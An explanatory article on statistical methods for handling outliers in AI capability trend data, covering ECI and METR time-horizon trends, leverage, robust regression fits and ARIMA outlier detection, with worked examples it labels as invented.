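# Outliers in AI capability trends: robust fitting, outlier correction and the risk of discarding real jumps

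## How AI capability trends are measured and extended into forecasts

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from a chart that plots some measure of capability against release date, with one point for each AI model. The forecaster fits a line through the best models of the past few years and extends it to estimate how soon a system might, for example, complete a month of skilled programming unaided. These charts often include only a dozen or so releases from three or four companies, so an outlier, meaning a release whose score is far from the trend in the others, can shift the forecast considerably. Statisticians have methods for finding and correcting outliers, but whether those methods help with AI depends partly on what the points represent and how the forecaster fits the line.

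### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. For example, OpenAI's o1 and its stronger successor, o3, would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. A single benchmark is therefore informative only while models score between these extremes, which is too short a period to show a long trend.

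Ho and colleagues get round this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They suppose that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, the score is 88%; at 4 it is 98%, and at 6 it is 99.8%. The step from 2 to 4 adds ten percentage points and the equal step from 4 to 6 adds fewer than two, which is saturation in arithmetic form.

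A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the 1,324 observed scores, which cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were not evaluated on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The fit does not use release dates, so if estimated capability rises almost linearly over time, the procedure has not forced it to.

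The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated scale of AI capability. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by fixing the scores of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between these two models.

A single capability score hides differences between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay, raises a deeper objection: the modelling assumptions determine which steps on the scale count as equal, much as going from an IQ of 115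 to 130 is not really the same gain as going from 85 to 100. This matters particularly for outliers, because stretching or compressing the upper part of the scale can move a release on or off the trend line with no change in what the model can do.

### Capability in hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for risky capabilities, uses a more intuitive unit called the time horizon. This is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations as the task length. It runs the AI agent six times on each task. It then fits an S-curve for the probability of success against task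 length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

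Charts of the time horizon usually show its logarithm, partly because horizons have grown from about a second for GPT-2 in 2019 to many hours now, and on a linear axis everything before the last year or two would look flat. The more important reason is that growth has been roughly exponential. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, its base-2 logarithm rises by one every *d* months, so the plot is a straight line with slope 1/*d*. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits for models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential was much better than the other two. Ho and colleagues also found that the other measure, estimated capability, predicts the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85), so a fixed gain in capability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor.

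Equal multiples of the time horizon look the same on a logarithmic chart but are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An ordinary improvement that takes a model through the 2-to-30-minute range could look like a jump above the trend.

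A single time-horizon estimate is not very precise. Writing for METR, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which lowered the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others.

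The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend holds up because errors in single models largely cancel out or shift every model together, but a judgement about one unusual release doesn't have that protection.

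METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was around 7 months. The horizon would grow a little over threefold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. Starting from 27 hours, a model would reach 167 hours, METR's figure for a working month, in about nine and a half months at the newer rate and about eighteen at the older.

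### Fitting the line

Companies release many small, cheap models whose scores carry little information about the best that anyone can build. Analysts therefore often keep only the models that set a new record on the measure when released, a sequence called the frontier series.

In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI split the ECI frontier into two series. The first contains ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The second contains thirteen reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. The first series rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The split was itself a judgment about the data, based on Epoch's earlier finding of evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

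Both lines are ordinary least-squares fits. Each has the form *a* + *bt*, where *t* is the release date, *b* is the slope and *a* is the level at the start. A model's residual is its score minus the line's value on its release date. The fit uses the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Squaring makes a residual of 4 count sixteen times as much as a residual of 1, so one distant point can move the line a long way, especially if it is near either end of the series.

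The scores below are Epoch's, and the last two columns follow from its fitted line.

| Release | Model | ECI | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 137.30 | −0.66 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 145.06 | −0.43 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.06 | 145.68 | +1.38 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 147.82 | −0.31 |
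| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 154.07 | −1.01 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 154.96 | +0.11 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 157.14 | −0.92 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 158.23 | +0.32 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

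The residuals have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, roughly a month's progress, and the line accounts for about 98% of the variation in the scores. The 98% is weaker evidence of a good fit than it seems, because a sequence of records can only go up and almost any rising line will fit it fairly well. The scores are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, which includes the central score of the previous model in the series.

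### Reading off a future date

The forecast origin is the date of the last observation, here 9 June 2026, and the forecast starts from it. The trend line reaches 169.91 on 31 December 2026, and Epoch gives a 90% prediction interval of 166.19 to 176.32 for that date. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. It has to be wider than an interval for the line alone because a new model will scatter around the line as the old ones did.

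Epoch builds its interval by bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty in a dataset by resampling it many times. It has 500 resampled versions of the ECI, each with slightly different model scores. For each version, it refits the frontier line and places around it a Student-*t* distribution (a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal curve) as wide as the scatter of that version's residuals. It then averages the 500 distributions for a given date and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as the interval. The refitting widens the interval considerably. The standard textbook formula, which treats the thirteen central scores as exact, gives 167.3 to 172.5 for the same date, about half the width.

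Even the wider interval assumes that the straight line continues. It allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the trend, but not for a change in the trend itself. Similarly, Ho and colleagues call their own three-year extrapolation naive because a line fitted to dates contains no information about what drives progress, so it cannot account for a driver running out. The interval also applies only to the next model on the frontier, which may be slow to come. No model released up to mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, and by then the line had risen two points above that model's score.

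Regression is not the only way to extend a series. It treats each residual as a passing deviation, so that however far the last release landed from the line, the forecast for the next one is back on it. An ARIMA model (the letters stand for autoregressive integrated moving average) predicts a value, or its change, from past values and past errors. The "autoregressive" part uses the past values and the "moving average" part the past errors; "integrated" means that the model works with changes and adds them up to recover the level. The simplest case that suits a growing series is the random walk with drift:

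*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + δ + εₜ.

In a random walk with drift, each value is the previous one plus an average change δ (the drift) and an unpredictable shock ε. The forecast *h* steps ahead is the last value plus *h*δ. The series does not return to a trend line, so each shock permanently shifts later values, and the standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the square root of *h*. The estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last observations. In Epoch's series these are 136.64 and 162.48, 635 days apart, which gives a drift of 14.9 points a year and a forecast of 170.8 for 31 December 2026. This is within a point of the regression line's forecast, but only because the last observation, Claude Fable 5, happened to fall close to that line.

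Suppose instead that a company releases a model on 31 December 2026 that scores 180, nearly four points above the top of Epoch's interval. A forecaster who excludes the new model and keeps the old line gets a forecast of 184 for the end of 2027. Adding the model to the other thirteen and refitting the line gives 190. The random walk gives 199, because it starts from the new score and uses a drift that the new score has also raised. The treatment of one model therefore changes the forecast by up to 15 points, about a year of progress at the recent rate.

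METR faced a version of this problem in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks. A score of 180 could come from a flaw in the testing, a one-off advance that the next few releases do not build on, or a lasting change in the level or pace of progress. The forecaster has to decide whether to keep the point, discount it or change the forecasting model before later releases can help show which explanation is right.

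## How one release moves a fitted line, and how robust regression resists it

An outlier near either end of the series moves a least-squares line so far because it tilts the line, while one in the middle mostly just raises or lowers it. The size of the effect follows from the formula for the fitted slope,

*b* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)*y*ᵢ / *S*, with *S* = Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²,

where *t*ᵢ is the date of release *i*, *y*ᵢ is its score and *t̄* is the average date. The line also has to pass through the average date and the average score. Suppose the score of release *j* is too high by an amount *e*. With *n* releases, the average score rises by *e*/*n* and the slope by *e*(*t*ⱼ − *t̄*)/*S*, so at any date *t* the line rises by

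*e* × [1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)(*t*ⱼ − *t̄*)/*S*].

At the release's own date the expression in square brackets becomes

*h* = 1/*n* + (*t*ⱼ − *t̄*)²/*S*.

This is the release's leverage, the share of its error that the line absorbs. Leverage does not depend on the scores (Hoaglin and Welsch, 1978, *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*), so a forecaster can calculate it from the release dates before anyone has tested the model.

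For *n* equally spaced releases, the leverage of the last one is (4*n* − 2)/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With eight releases that is 30/72, or about 0.42. If the newest of the eight scores is 6 points too high, the line at that date rises by 2.5 points, and the residual increases by only the other 3.5. Leverage falls slowly as the series grows, to 0.27 with thirteen releases and 0.19 with twenty.

Real release dates are unevenly spaced, so the first and last models in a series can have different leverage. In Epoch AI's series of thirteen reasoning models, the newest, Claude Fable 5, has a leverage of 0.25, but the oldest, o1-mini, has 0.36, because the early releases are further apart. The slope of 14 points a year therefore depends more on the model that Epoch chose as the start of the series than on the latest one. The hypothetical model that scores 180 on 31 December 2026 would have a leverage of 0.37.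 It would score 10.1 points above the old line and raise the fitted line by 3.7 points on that date, and by more at every later date.

Hoaglin and Welsch suggest paying particular attention to any point with more than twice the average leverage, which for a straight line means more than 4/*n*. o1-mini exceeds this threshold, but Claude Fable 5 does not. In an evenly spaced series, the newest release never exceeds it, even though no other release has more leverage, because its leverage is (4*n* − 2)/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is always less than 4/*n*.

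### An error of 6 points in a series of nine

An invented series of nine quarterly releases has scores of 140.9, 142.4, 146.6, 151.1, 154.8, 156.7, 160.1, 165.4 and 168.0. The least-squares slope is 14 points a year, close to the pace of Epoch's series, and the forecast for one year after the last release is 182.0.

Suppose a flaw in the test inflates the newest score by 6 points, to 174.0. Measured in years, *S* is 3.75 and the newest release is one year after the average date, so the slope rises by 6 × 1/3.75 = 1.6 points a year. The average score rises by 6/9, or 0.67. The forecast date is two years after the average date, so the forecast rises by 0.67 + 2 × 1.6, or about 3.9 points. This is nearly two thirds of the 6-point error, and the share grows as the forecast date moves further ahead.

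If the same error affects the fifth release instead, the slope does not change, because that release falls on the average date and *t*ⱼ − *t̄* is zero. The whole line rises by 0.67 points, and so does the forecast.

That calculation keeps all nine releases in the fit. A frontier series includes only record scores, so an inflated fifth score of 160.8 would also exclude the next two releases, at 156.7 and 160.1. Refitting the remaining seven gives a slope of 14.4 and a forecast of 184.0. A faulty score in the middle of a frontier series can therefore still distort the fit somewhat by excluding later releases.

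### Why ordinary screening misses the error

The obvious safeguard is to fit the line, look for unusually large residuals and investigate them. To make residuals comparable, analysts usually divide each one by its estimated standard error:

*r* = residual / (*s*√(1 − *h*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the residuals, with *n* − 2 as the divisor. Many textbooks call *r* a studentized residual, and a common rule is to flag anything beyond 3.

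This rule can't work in a short series. Leaving a release out of the fit lowers the sum of squared residuals by residual²/(1 − *h*), an identity that Hoaglin and Welsch use to avoid refitting the line. The reduction can't exceed the whole sum, which equals (*n* − 2)*s*², so *r*² can't exceed *n* − 2. With eight releases, *r* can't exceed 2.45, and a cut-off of 3 never flags a release, however wrong its score is. *r* can exceed 3 only if the series has at least twelve releases. With Epoch's thirteen, the limit is 3.32, and a release would have to account for about 82% of the sum of squares to reach the cut-off.

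In the nine-release example, the studentized residual cannot exceed 2.65. The inflated score of 174.0 has a studentized residual of 2.37, which looks unremarkable. If the error were 60 points instead of 6, the studentized residual would rise only to 2.64, because the larger error would inflate *s* almost in proportion to the raw residual.

A better check fits the line without the suspect release, then measures that release's distance from the line relative to the scatter of the other releases alone. Some authors, including Hoaglin and Welsch, reserve the term "Studentized" for this version. The resulting value has no upper limit. For the inflated release it is 4.97, which exceeds the 5% threshold of about 4.2 (adjusted for checking nine releases), so this check catches an error that the ordinary one misses.

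Leaving out one release at a time works less well when there are two errors. Suppose the same flaw also inflates the eighth score by 6 points, which might happen if both models came from one company or were scored on the same faulty test. With the ninth release left out, the eighth still pulls the line up and widens the scatter, and the ninth release's figure falls from 4.97 to 0.95. Statisticians call it masking when an outlier goes undetected because it, or another outlier, has distorted the fit or the error estimate.

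Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, argue that the most harmful outliers are the most likely to be masked, because they can pull the fit toward themselves until they lie close to it. One of their examples uses nine measurements on each of 677 television parts from a new Philips production line. Classical distances from the average showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances from a robust estimate of the average showed a strongly deviating group between parts 491 and 565. Hubert and colleagues therefore prefer to find a fit that outliers can't distort, then look for large residuals from it.

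### Three robust fits

The methods below fit a straight line but limit the influence of unusual points in different ways. Statisticians compare them partly by breakdown point, the smallest fraction of observations that can move the estimate without limit when replaced with arbitrary values. For least squares it is 1/*n*, because one extreme enough point can move the line anywhere. The other usual measure is efficiency, which compares a method's precision with that of least squares when the errors are normally distributed and there are no outliers.

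**Huber regression** starts with the least-squares line. It then estimates the scatter with a measure that one large residual can't inflate, typically the median absolute residual divided by 0.6745. Releases within 1.345 times this scatter of the line keep a full weight of 1. A release further out gets a weight of 1.345 × scatter/|residual|, which limits its pull on the line to that of a release exactly at the threshold. The procedure refits the line with these weights, recalculates the scatter and repeats until the line stops changing. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give its efficiency as about 95%, so it loses little precision when the data are clean.

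In the nine-release example, the cap settles at 1.71 points. The newest release is 4.96 points above the final line, so it gets a weight of 0.34. The slope is 14.7 points a year and the forecast is 183.8, so Huber's method removes a little over half of the distortion.

It does not remove the rest because the cap limits a release's residual but not its leverage. Each release's effect on the slope is its capped residual multiplied by its distance in time from a reference date, which the method does not limit. In the final fit, these products must cancel out, whichever reference date is used. Measured from the fourth release, the newest is 5 quarters away and the distances of the other eight add up to 16 quarters, so together they can offset its effect. But if the ninth release had come more than three years after the eighth, its distance would exceed 16 quarters. Even with their residuals all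 at the cap, the other eight could not offset a ninth residual that was also at the cap. The line would then have to pass within the cap of the ninth score, whatever that score was, and the faulty release would appear to fit well.

This is why Yu and colleagues give Huber's method a breakdown point of only 1/*n*, no better than least squares. Their definition allows the replaced point to have any date and any score, which is too pessimistic for AI releases, whose dates are public and rarely wrong. With the actual quarterly dates, an error of 60 points in the newest score gives the same Huber line as an error of 6. But a record that arrives after a long gap has high leverage, and Huber's method offers little protection against an error in it, which is its real weakness here.

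**Theil–Sen regression** finds the slope by taking the median of the slopes between every pair of releases, rather than by using residuals. It then subtracts slope × date from each score and takes the median of the results as the line's starting level. Nine releases form 36 pairs, and the newest release belongs to only 8 of them. Its inflated score makes those 8 slopes too steep, but this moves the median only a few places up the sorted list. The fitted slope is 14.6 and the forecast is 183.6.

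Theil–Sen's breakdown point comes from counting pairs of releases. If a fraction ε of the releases is bad, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain no bad release. The median is safe while these clean pairs are the majority, which holds until ε reaches 1 − 1/√2, or 29.3%. In a series of nine releases, Theil–Sen therefore withstands two bad scores, which leave 21 of the 36 pairs clean, but not three, which leave only 15.

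**Least trimmed squares** fits the line to a subset of *k* releases, where the analyst chooses *k*, and ignores the rest. In principle the computer fits an ordinary line to every subset of that size and keeps the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, although practical programs use shortcuts for long series. Hubert and colleagues describe two common choices of *k*: about three quarters of the data, which gives a breakdown point of roughly 25%, and just over half, which gives the highest breakdown point available, close to 50%. For a short series, the formula in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives the exact maximum, which is 4/9 for a straight line through nine points.

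With *k* = 7, the best subset of the nine releases leaves out the inflated newest score and the second release, whose score is valid but 1.1 points below the trend. The method has to drop two releases, and the second fits next worst. The slope is 13.6 and the forecast is 181.4. Most software then restores every release whose residual from the trimmed line is not extreme and fits an ordinary line to the resulting set. Here that step restores the second release, leaves out only the inflated 174.0 and recovers the correct slope of 14.0. The recovery is exact because the example puts the true newest score precisely on the trend, whereas real data would leave some error.

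With *k* = 5, the method breaks down only at four bad scores, but the result is much worse. The best-fitting five releases have a sum of squares of 0.866 and give a slope of 12.9 and a forecast of 179.4. The second to fifth releases and the faulty newest score happen to lie almost on a straight line, so their sum of squares is nearly as low, at 0.873. Raising the first release's score by just 0.1 points makes this subset fit better, and the slope jumps to 18.1 and the forecast to 192.

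A breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays bounded, not that it is accurate, and a method that needs only five points can easily find five that line up by chance. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency of about 8% for least trimmed squares, so it needs roughly twelve times as many observations as least squares for the same precision on clean data. They note that statisticians mainly use it as a starting line for more efficient methods. The half-sample version is hard to recommend for a dozen frontier releases.

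### When the unusual score is correct

The table compares the five fits under two assumptions. Under the first, the score of 174.0 is faulty and the series will reach 182.0 in a year. Under the second, the score is correct and marks a level shift (a lasting jump), so the series will reach 188.0 in a year.

| Fit | Slope, points a year | One-year forecast | Error if 174.0 is faulty | Error if 174.0 is correct |
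|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 15.6 | 185.9 | +3.9 | −2.1 |
| Huber | 14.7 | 183.8 | +1.8 | −4.2 |
| Theil–Sen | 14.6 | 183.6 | +1.6 | −4.4 |
| Least trimmed squares, 7 of 9 | 13.6 | 181.4 | −0.6 | −6.6 |
| The same, with the final refit | 14.0 | 182.0 | 0.0 | −6.0 |

Every robust fit does better than least squares if the score is faulty and worse if it is correct. This is the main objection to using these methods on the newest release. The nine numbers are the same either way, so no calculation on them can show whether the score is correct. Using a robust method in effect means assuming that the minority of points is wrong, and the first release to reflect a real change is always in the minority.

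The assumption can fail even in large datasets with good measurements. Hubert and colleagues fitted a regression to 56,744 stars and found a sizeable group far from the line that most followed. These were giant stars, which astronomers already knew to behave differently. The trimmed fit correctly separated them from the rest, but deleting them as errors would have discarded valid observations of a different kind of object. *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) similarly warns that removing too many points can leave a regression that no longer describes the relationship the analyst wanted to study.

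Hoaglin and Welsch, writing about ordinary regression, say that decisions to exclude a point "cannot be made automatically" and that extreme points usually carry the most information about the slope. Leaving out the newest of the nine releases, even if its score was faulty, raises the standard error of the slope by about 20% for a given amount of scatter. If a discrepant score is clearly accurate, Hoaglin and Welsch suggest questioning the straight line instead of excluding the point.

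A robust fit is still useful as a warning. If Huber or Theil–Sen gives nearly the same forecast as least squares, no single release is shifting the forecast much. A gap of two points, as in the example, is a reason to check the newest score before relying on the line.

If the change is real, later releases will eventually change each method's fit, and simple counting shows how long that takes. Suppose there is no scatter and the pace doubles after the eighth quarterly release, so that new releases lie on a steeper line starting from that point.

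- Least squares moves with the first new release, though it keeps averaging the old pace with the new.
- Huber's method gives only limited ground to the first two. At the third, the new releases' distances from the fourth release add up to 5 + 6 + 7 = 18 quarters, more than the 16 of the old ones, and the line has to move towards them.
- Theil–Sen holds to the old slope through three new releases, when 28 of the 55 pairs still join two old releases. It starts to move at the fourth, when the old pairs are 28 out of 66.
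- Least trimmed squares with three quarters of the data can also ignore three. At the fourth it must use nine releases out of twelve, and only eight lie on the old line.
- The half-sample version ignores seven new releases and then switches completely at the eighth, two years after the change began.

The delay is longer when the history is longer, because new releases have more old ones to outweigh. If the history were Epoch's thirteen reasoning models, Theil–Sen would keep the old slope until the sixth new record, and half-sample trimming would keep it until the thirteenth. Records in that series have come about every 53 days, so the delays would be around 10 months and 23 months. To react sooner, a forecaster needs a method that compares the different ways a series can continue after an unusual value, as the outlier procedure for ARIMA models tries to do.

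## Iterative outlier detection and correction in ARIMA models

The outlier procedure for ARIMA models uses the scores of later releases to judge whether an unusual score was a one-off error, a jump that fades or a jump that lasts, since each would be followed by different scores. No published study appears to apply the full procedure to AI capability scores. The evidence on how well it works comes from simulations and from economic and other official statistics. The AI examples below are invented.

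Fox (1972) distinguished an error that affects a single observation from an unusual shock that carries over into later ones. Box and Tiao's *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) modelled the effect of an event on a time series while allowing for the series' own dynamics, with Los Angeles smog and the consumer price index as examples. To use this method, the analyst must know when the event happened and specify how its effect develops. Chang, Tiao and Chen (1988) searched for outliers at unknown dates, and Tsay (1988) included lasting jumps in the same search. Both procedures find one outlier at a time, remove its effect and search again, so an early mistake can distort what follows. Chen and Liu's *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (1993) added steps that estimate the effects of all the outliers together.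 This version is still used, for example in the R package that accompanies López-de-Lacalle's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series*.

### Four types of outlier

Chen and Liu model the observed series as an ordinary ARIMA series plus the effect of each outlier. The table shows how much an outlier of initial size ω changes the score *k* releases later, where *k* = 0 is the unusual release itself.

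| Type | Effect after *k* releases | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | ω at *k* = 0, then 0 | Leaked test questions inflate one model's score, and later models take a clean test |
| Temporary change | ωδᵏ, with δ between 0 and 1 | A company releases an unusually expensive model early, and its lead over the old trend shrinks with each later release |
| Level shift | ω at every *k* | A new training method gives a one-off gain that all later models keep |
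| Innovational outlier | ωψₖ | An unusually large advance carries over to later models in the same proportion as ordinary advances do |

The analyst chooses δ, and Chen and Liu recommend 0.7. At that value, a temporary change of 5.8 points shrinks to 4.1 after one release, 2.8 after two and 2.0 after three. A temporary change becomes an additive outlier when δ = 0 and a level shift when δ = 1.

The weight ψₖ is the share of an ordinary shock that remains in the series *k* steps later, so the shape of an innovational outlier depends on the ARIMA model. If scores vary around a fixed trend and each deviation is 0.6 times the previous one plus a new shock, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and the jump fades. In a random walk with drift every weight is 1, because shocks last forever, so an innovational outlier and a level shift are identical. The ARIMA(0,1,1) model is an intermediate case:

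*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ − θεₜ₋₁.

This model suits a series whose true level follows a random walk and is measured with error. With θ = 0.6, an innovational outlier has its full effect at first, and 40% of that effect is permanent.

The types describe how an effect develops over time, not what caused it. An additive outlier could be a real but isolated advance, such as a huge model that nobody builds on. A level shift could be a measurement artefact if an evaluator switches to a more generous scoring method and uses it for every later model.

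### How later scores identify the type

The search works on residuals, the differences between each score and the ARIMA model's prediction from earlier scores. Each type of outlier leaves a different pattern in them. For a random walk with drift, the residual is the change since the last release minus the drift. An additive outlier of size ω produces a residual of +ω when the score jumps and −ω when it returns. A level shift produces only the +ω. A temporary change with δ = 0.7 produces +ω, then −0.3ω, −0.21ω and ever smaller negative residuals.

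For each type and each possible date, the computer estimates the size of the outlier by regressing the residuals *e*ₜ on the relevant pattern *x*ₜ (for a level shift here, 1 followed by zeros; for an additive outlier, 1, −1 and then zeros):

ω̂ = Σ*e*ₜ*x*ₜ / Σ*x*ₜ².

It then divides the estimate by its standard error, which gives the test statistic

τ = ω̂√(Σ*x*ₜ²) / σ̂,

where σ̂ is the estimated residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the ordinary shocks. If there is no outlier at a given date, τ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For a random walk with drift, the two simplest statistics are

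τ(level shift) = *e*₁/σ̂ and τ(additive) = (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/(√2 σ̂),

where *e*₁ is the residual at the suspect release and *e*₂ is the next one.

Suppose an analyst records the score of the best new model each quarter, and the scores follow a random walk with a drift of 3.5 points a quarter and a residual spread of 0.5. The last score was 160.0, so the random walk predicts 163.5. The new score is 169.3, which is 5.8 points above the prediction. The next prediction is 172.8, and the table shows two possible outcomes.

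| | Next residual −5.5 | Next residual +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Next score | 167.3 | 172.9 |
| τ, additive outlier | 16.0 | 8.1 |
| τ, temporary change | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| τ, level shift | 11.6 | 11.6 |

If the next score is 167.3, the series is almost back on its old path, which would have reached 167.0, and the additive outlier has the largest statistic. If the next score is 172.9, the gain has lasted and the level shift has the largest statistic. The first outcome could not occur in a frontier series, because its scores never fall.

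The level-shift statistic depends only on the jump, so it is 11.6 in both columns. The next score raises or lowers the other two statistics, and this determines which type the procedure chooses. With one later release and δ = 0.7, the procedure chooses a level shift if that release reverses less than about 15% of the jump, an additive outlier if it reverses more than about 60%, and a temporary change in between. Before the next release, all the statistics equal 11.6, so the data can't distinguish the types.

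Smaller jumps are harder to classify. If a true level shift is only four times the residual spread, or 2 points here, the level-shift statistic averages 4.0 and the temporary-change statistic averages about 3.7, even after many later releases. Ordinary scatter would make the temporary-change statistic larger about one time in five, and the forecaster would then expect a lasting gain to fade.

### The three stages

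The example assumed that the analyst knew the drift and the residual spread. In practice the analyst has to estimate them from a series that may contain outliers, and finding the outliers requires those same estimates. Chen and Liu therefore alternate between estimating the parameters and detecting outliers.

Stage I starts with an ordinary ARIMA fit to the original series. The procedure calculates τ for every outlier type at every date and finds the largest absolute value. If this value exceeds a critical value *C*, the procedure records the outlier, subtracts its estimated effect from the scores and residuals, and searches again. When no statistic exceeds *C*, the procedure refits the ARIMA model to the corrected series and repeats the search with the new parameters. The stage ends when a search finds no new outliers.

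Stage II estimates the sizes of all the recorded outliers together in one regression. If the weakest has a statistic below *C*, the procedure drops it and runs the regression again, until every remaining outlier passes. It then subtracts the estimated effects of those outliers from the original series and refits the ARIMA model. It repeats these steps until the residual spread barely changes. Chen and Liu suggest stopping when the relative change falls below 0.001.

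Stage III returns to the original series and repeats the detection and the joint regression, using the parameters from Stage II without refitting them. Those parameters should be less distorted than the initial estimates, so this stage may detect outliers that the first fit hid and drop false ones that it created.

The joint regression matters most when outliers are close together. Suppose a flaw inflates two consecutive scores by 6 points, and ignore the ordinary scatter. If the scores follow a random walk, the residuals are +6, 0 and −6. Testing each score separately for an additive outlier gives an estimate of only 3 points for each. Estimating the first, subtracting it and then estimating the second gives 3 and 4.5. Estimating both in one regression gives the correct values, 6 and 6.

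The search might represent the same two faulty scores as a level shift up followed by a level shift down. This fits equally well, because different combinations of outliers can have exactly the same effect on the series. The U.S. Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual* (2017), which documents the bureau's seasonal adjustment program, lists several such combinations. The program can also test whether consecutive level shifts cancel out. An analyst who sees a cancelling pair should consider whether a short run of bad scores caused it before concluding that capability rose and then fell.

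A real outlier can also cause false detections nearby. *Outliers in Time Series* (Burman and Otto, 1988) describes "shadows", which are false outliers of the opposite sign next to a large true one. Sometimes the first search finds only the shadow. In the quarterly example, the fall after the faulty score has a level-shift statistic of −11, large enough to look like a separate event. Once the regression includes the additive outlier at the previous release, both remaining residuals are 0.15 and the shadow disappears.

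### Estimating the spread without the outliers

Masking can also result from the estimate of σ, as it did for the studentized residuals of a regression line. Chen and Liu consider three estimates that limit the influence of large residuals:

- The median absolute deviation method uses nearly the same measure as Huber regression: 1.483 times the median distance of the residuals from their own median.
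- The trimmed method removes a fixed percentage of the largest residuals, such as 5%, and calculates the standard deviation of the rest.
- The omit-one method leaves out only the residual at the date under test.

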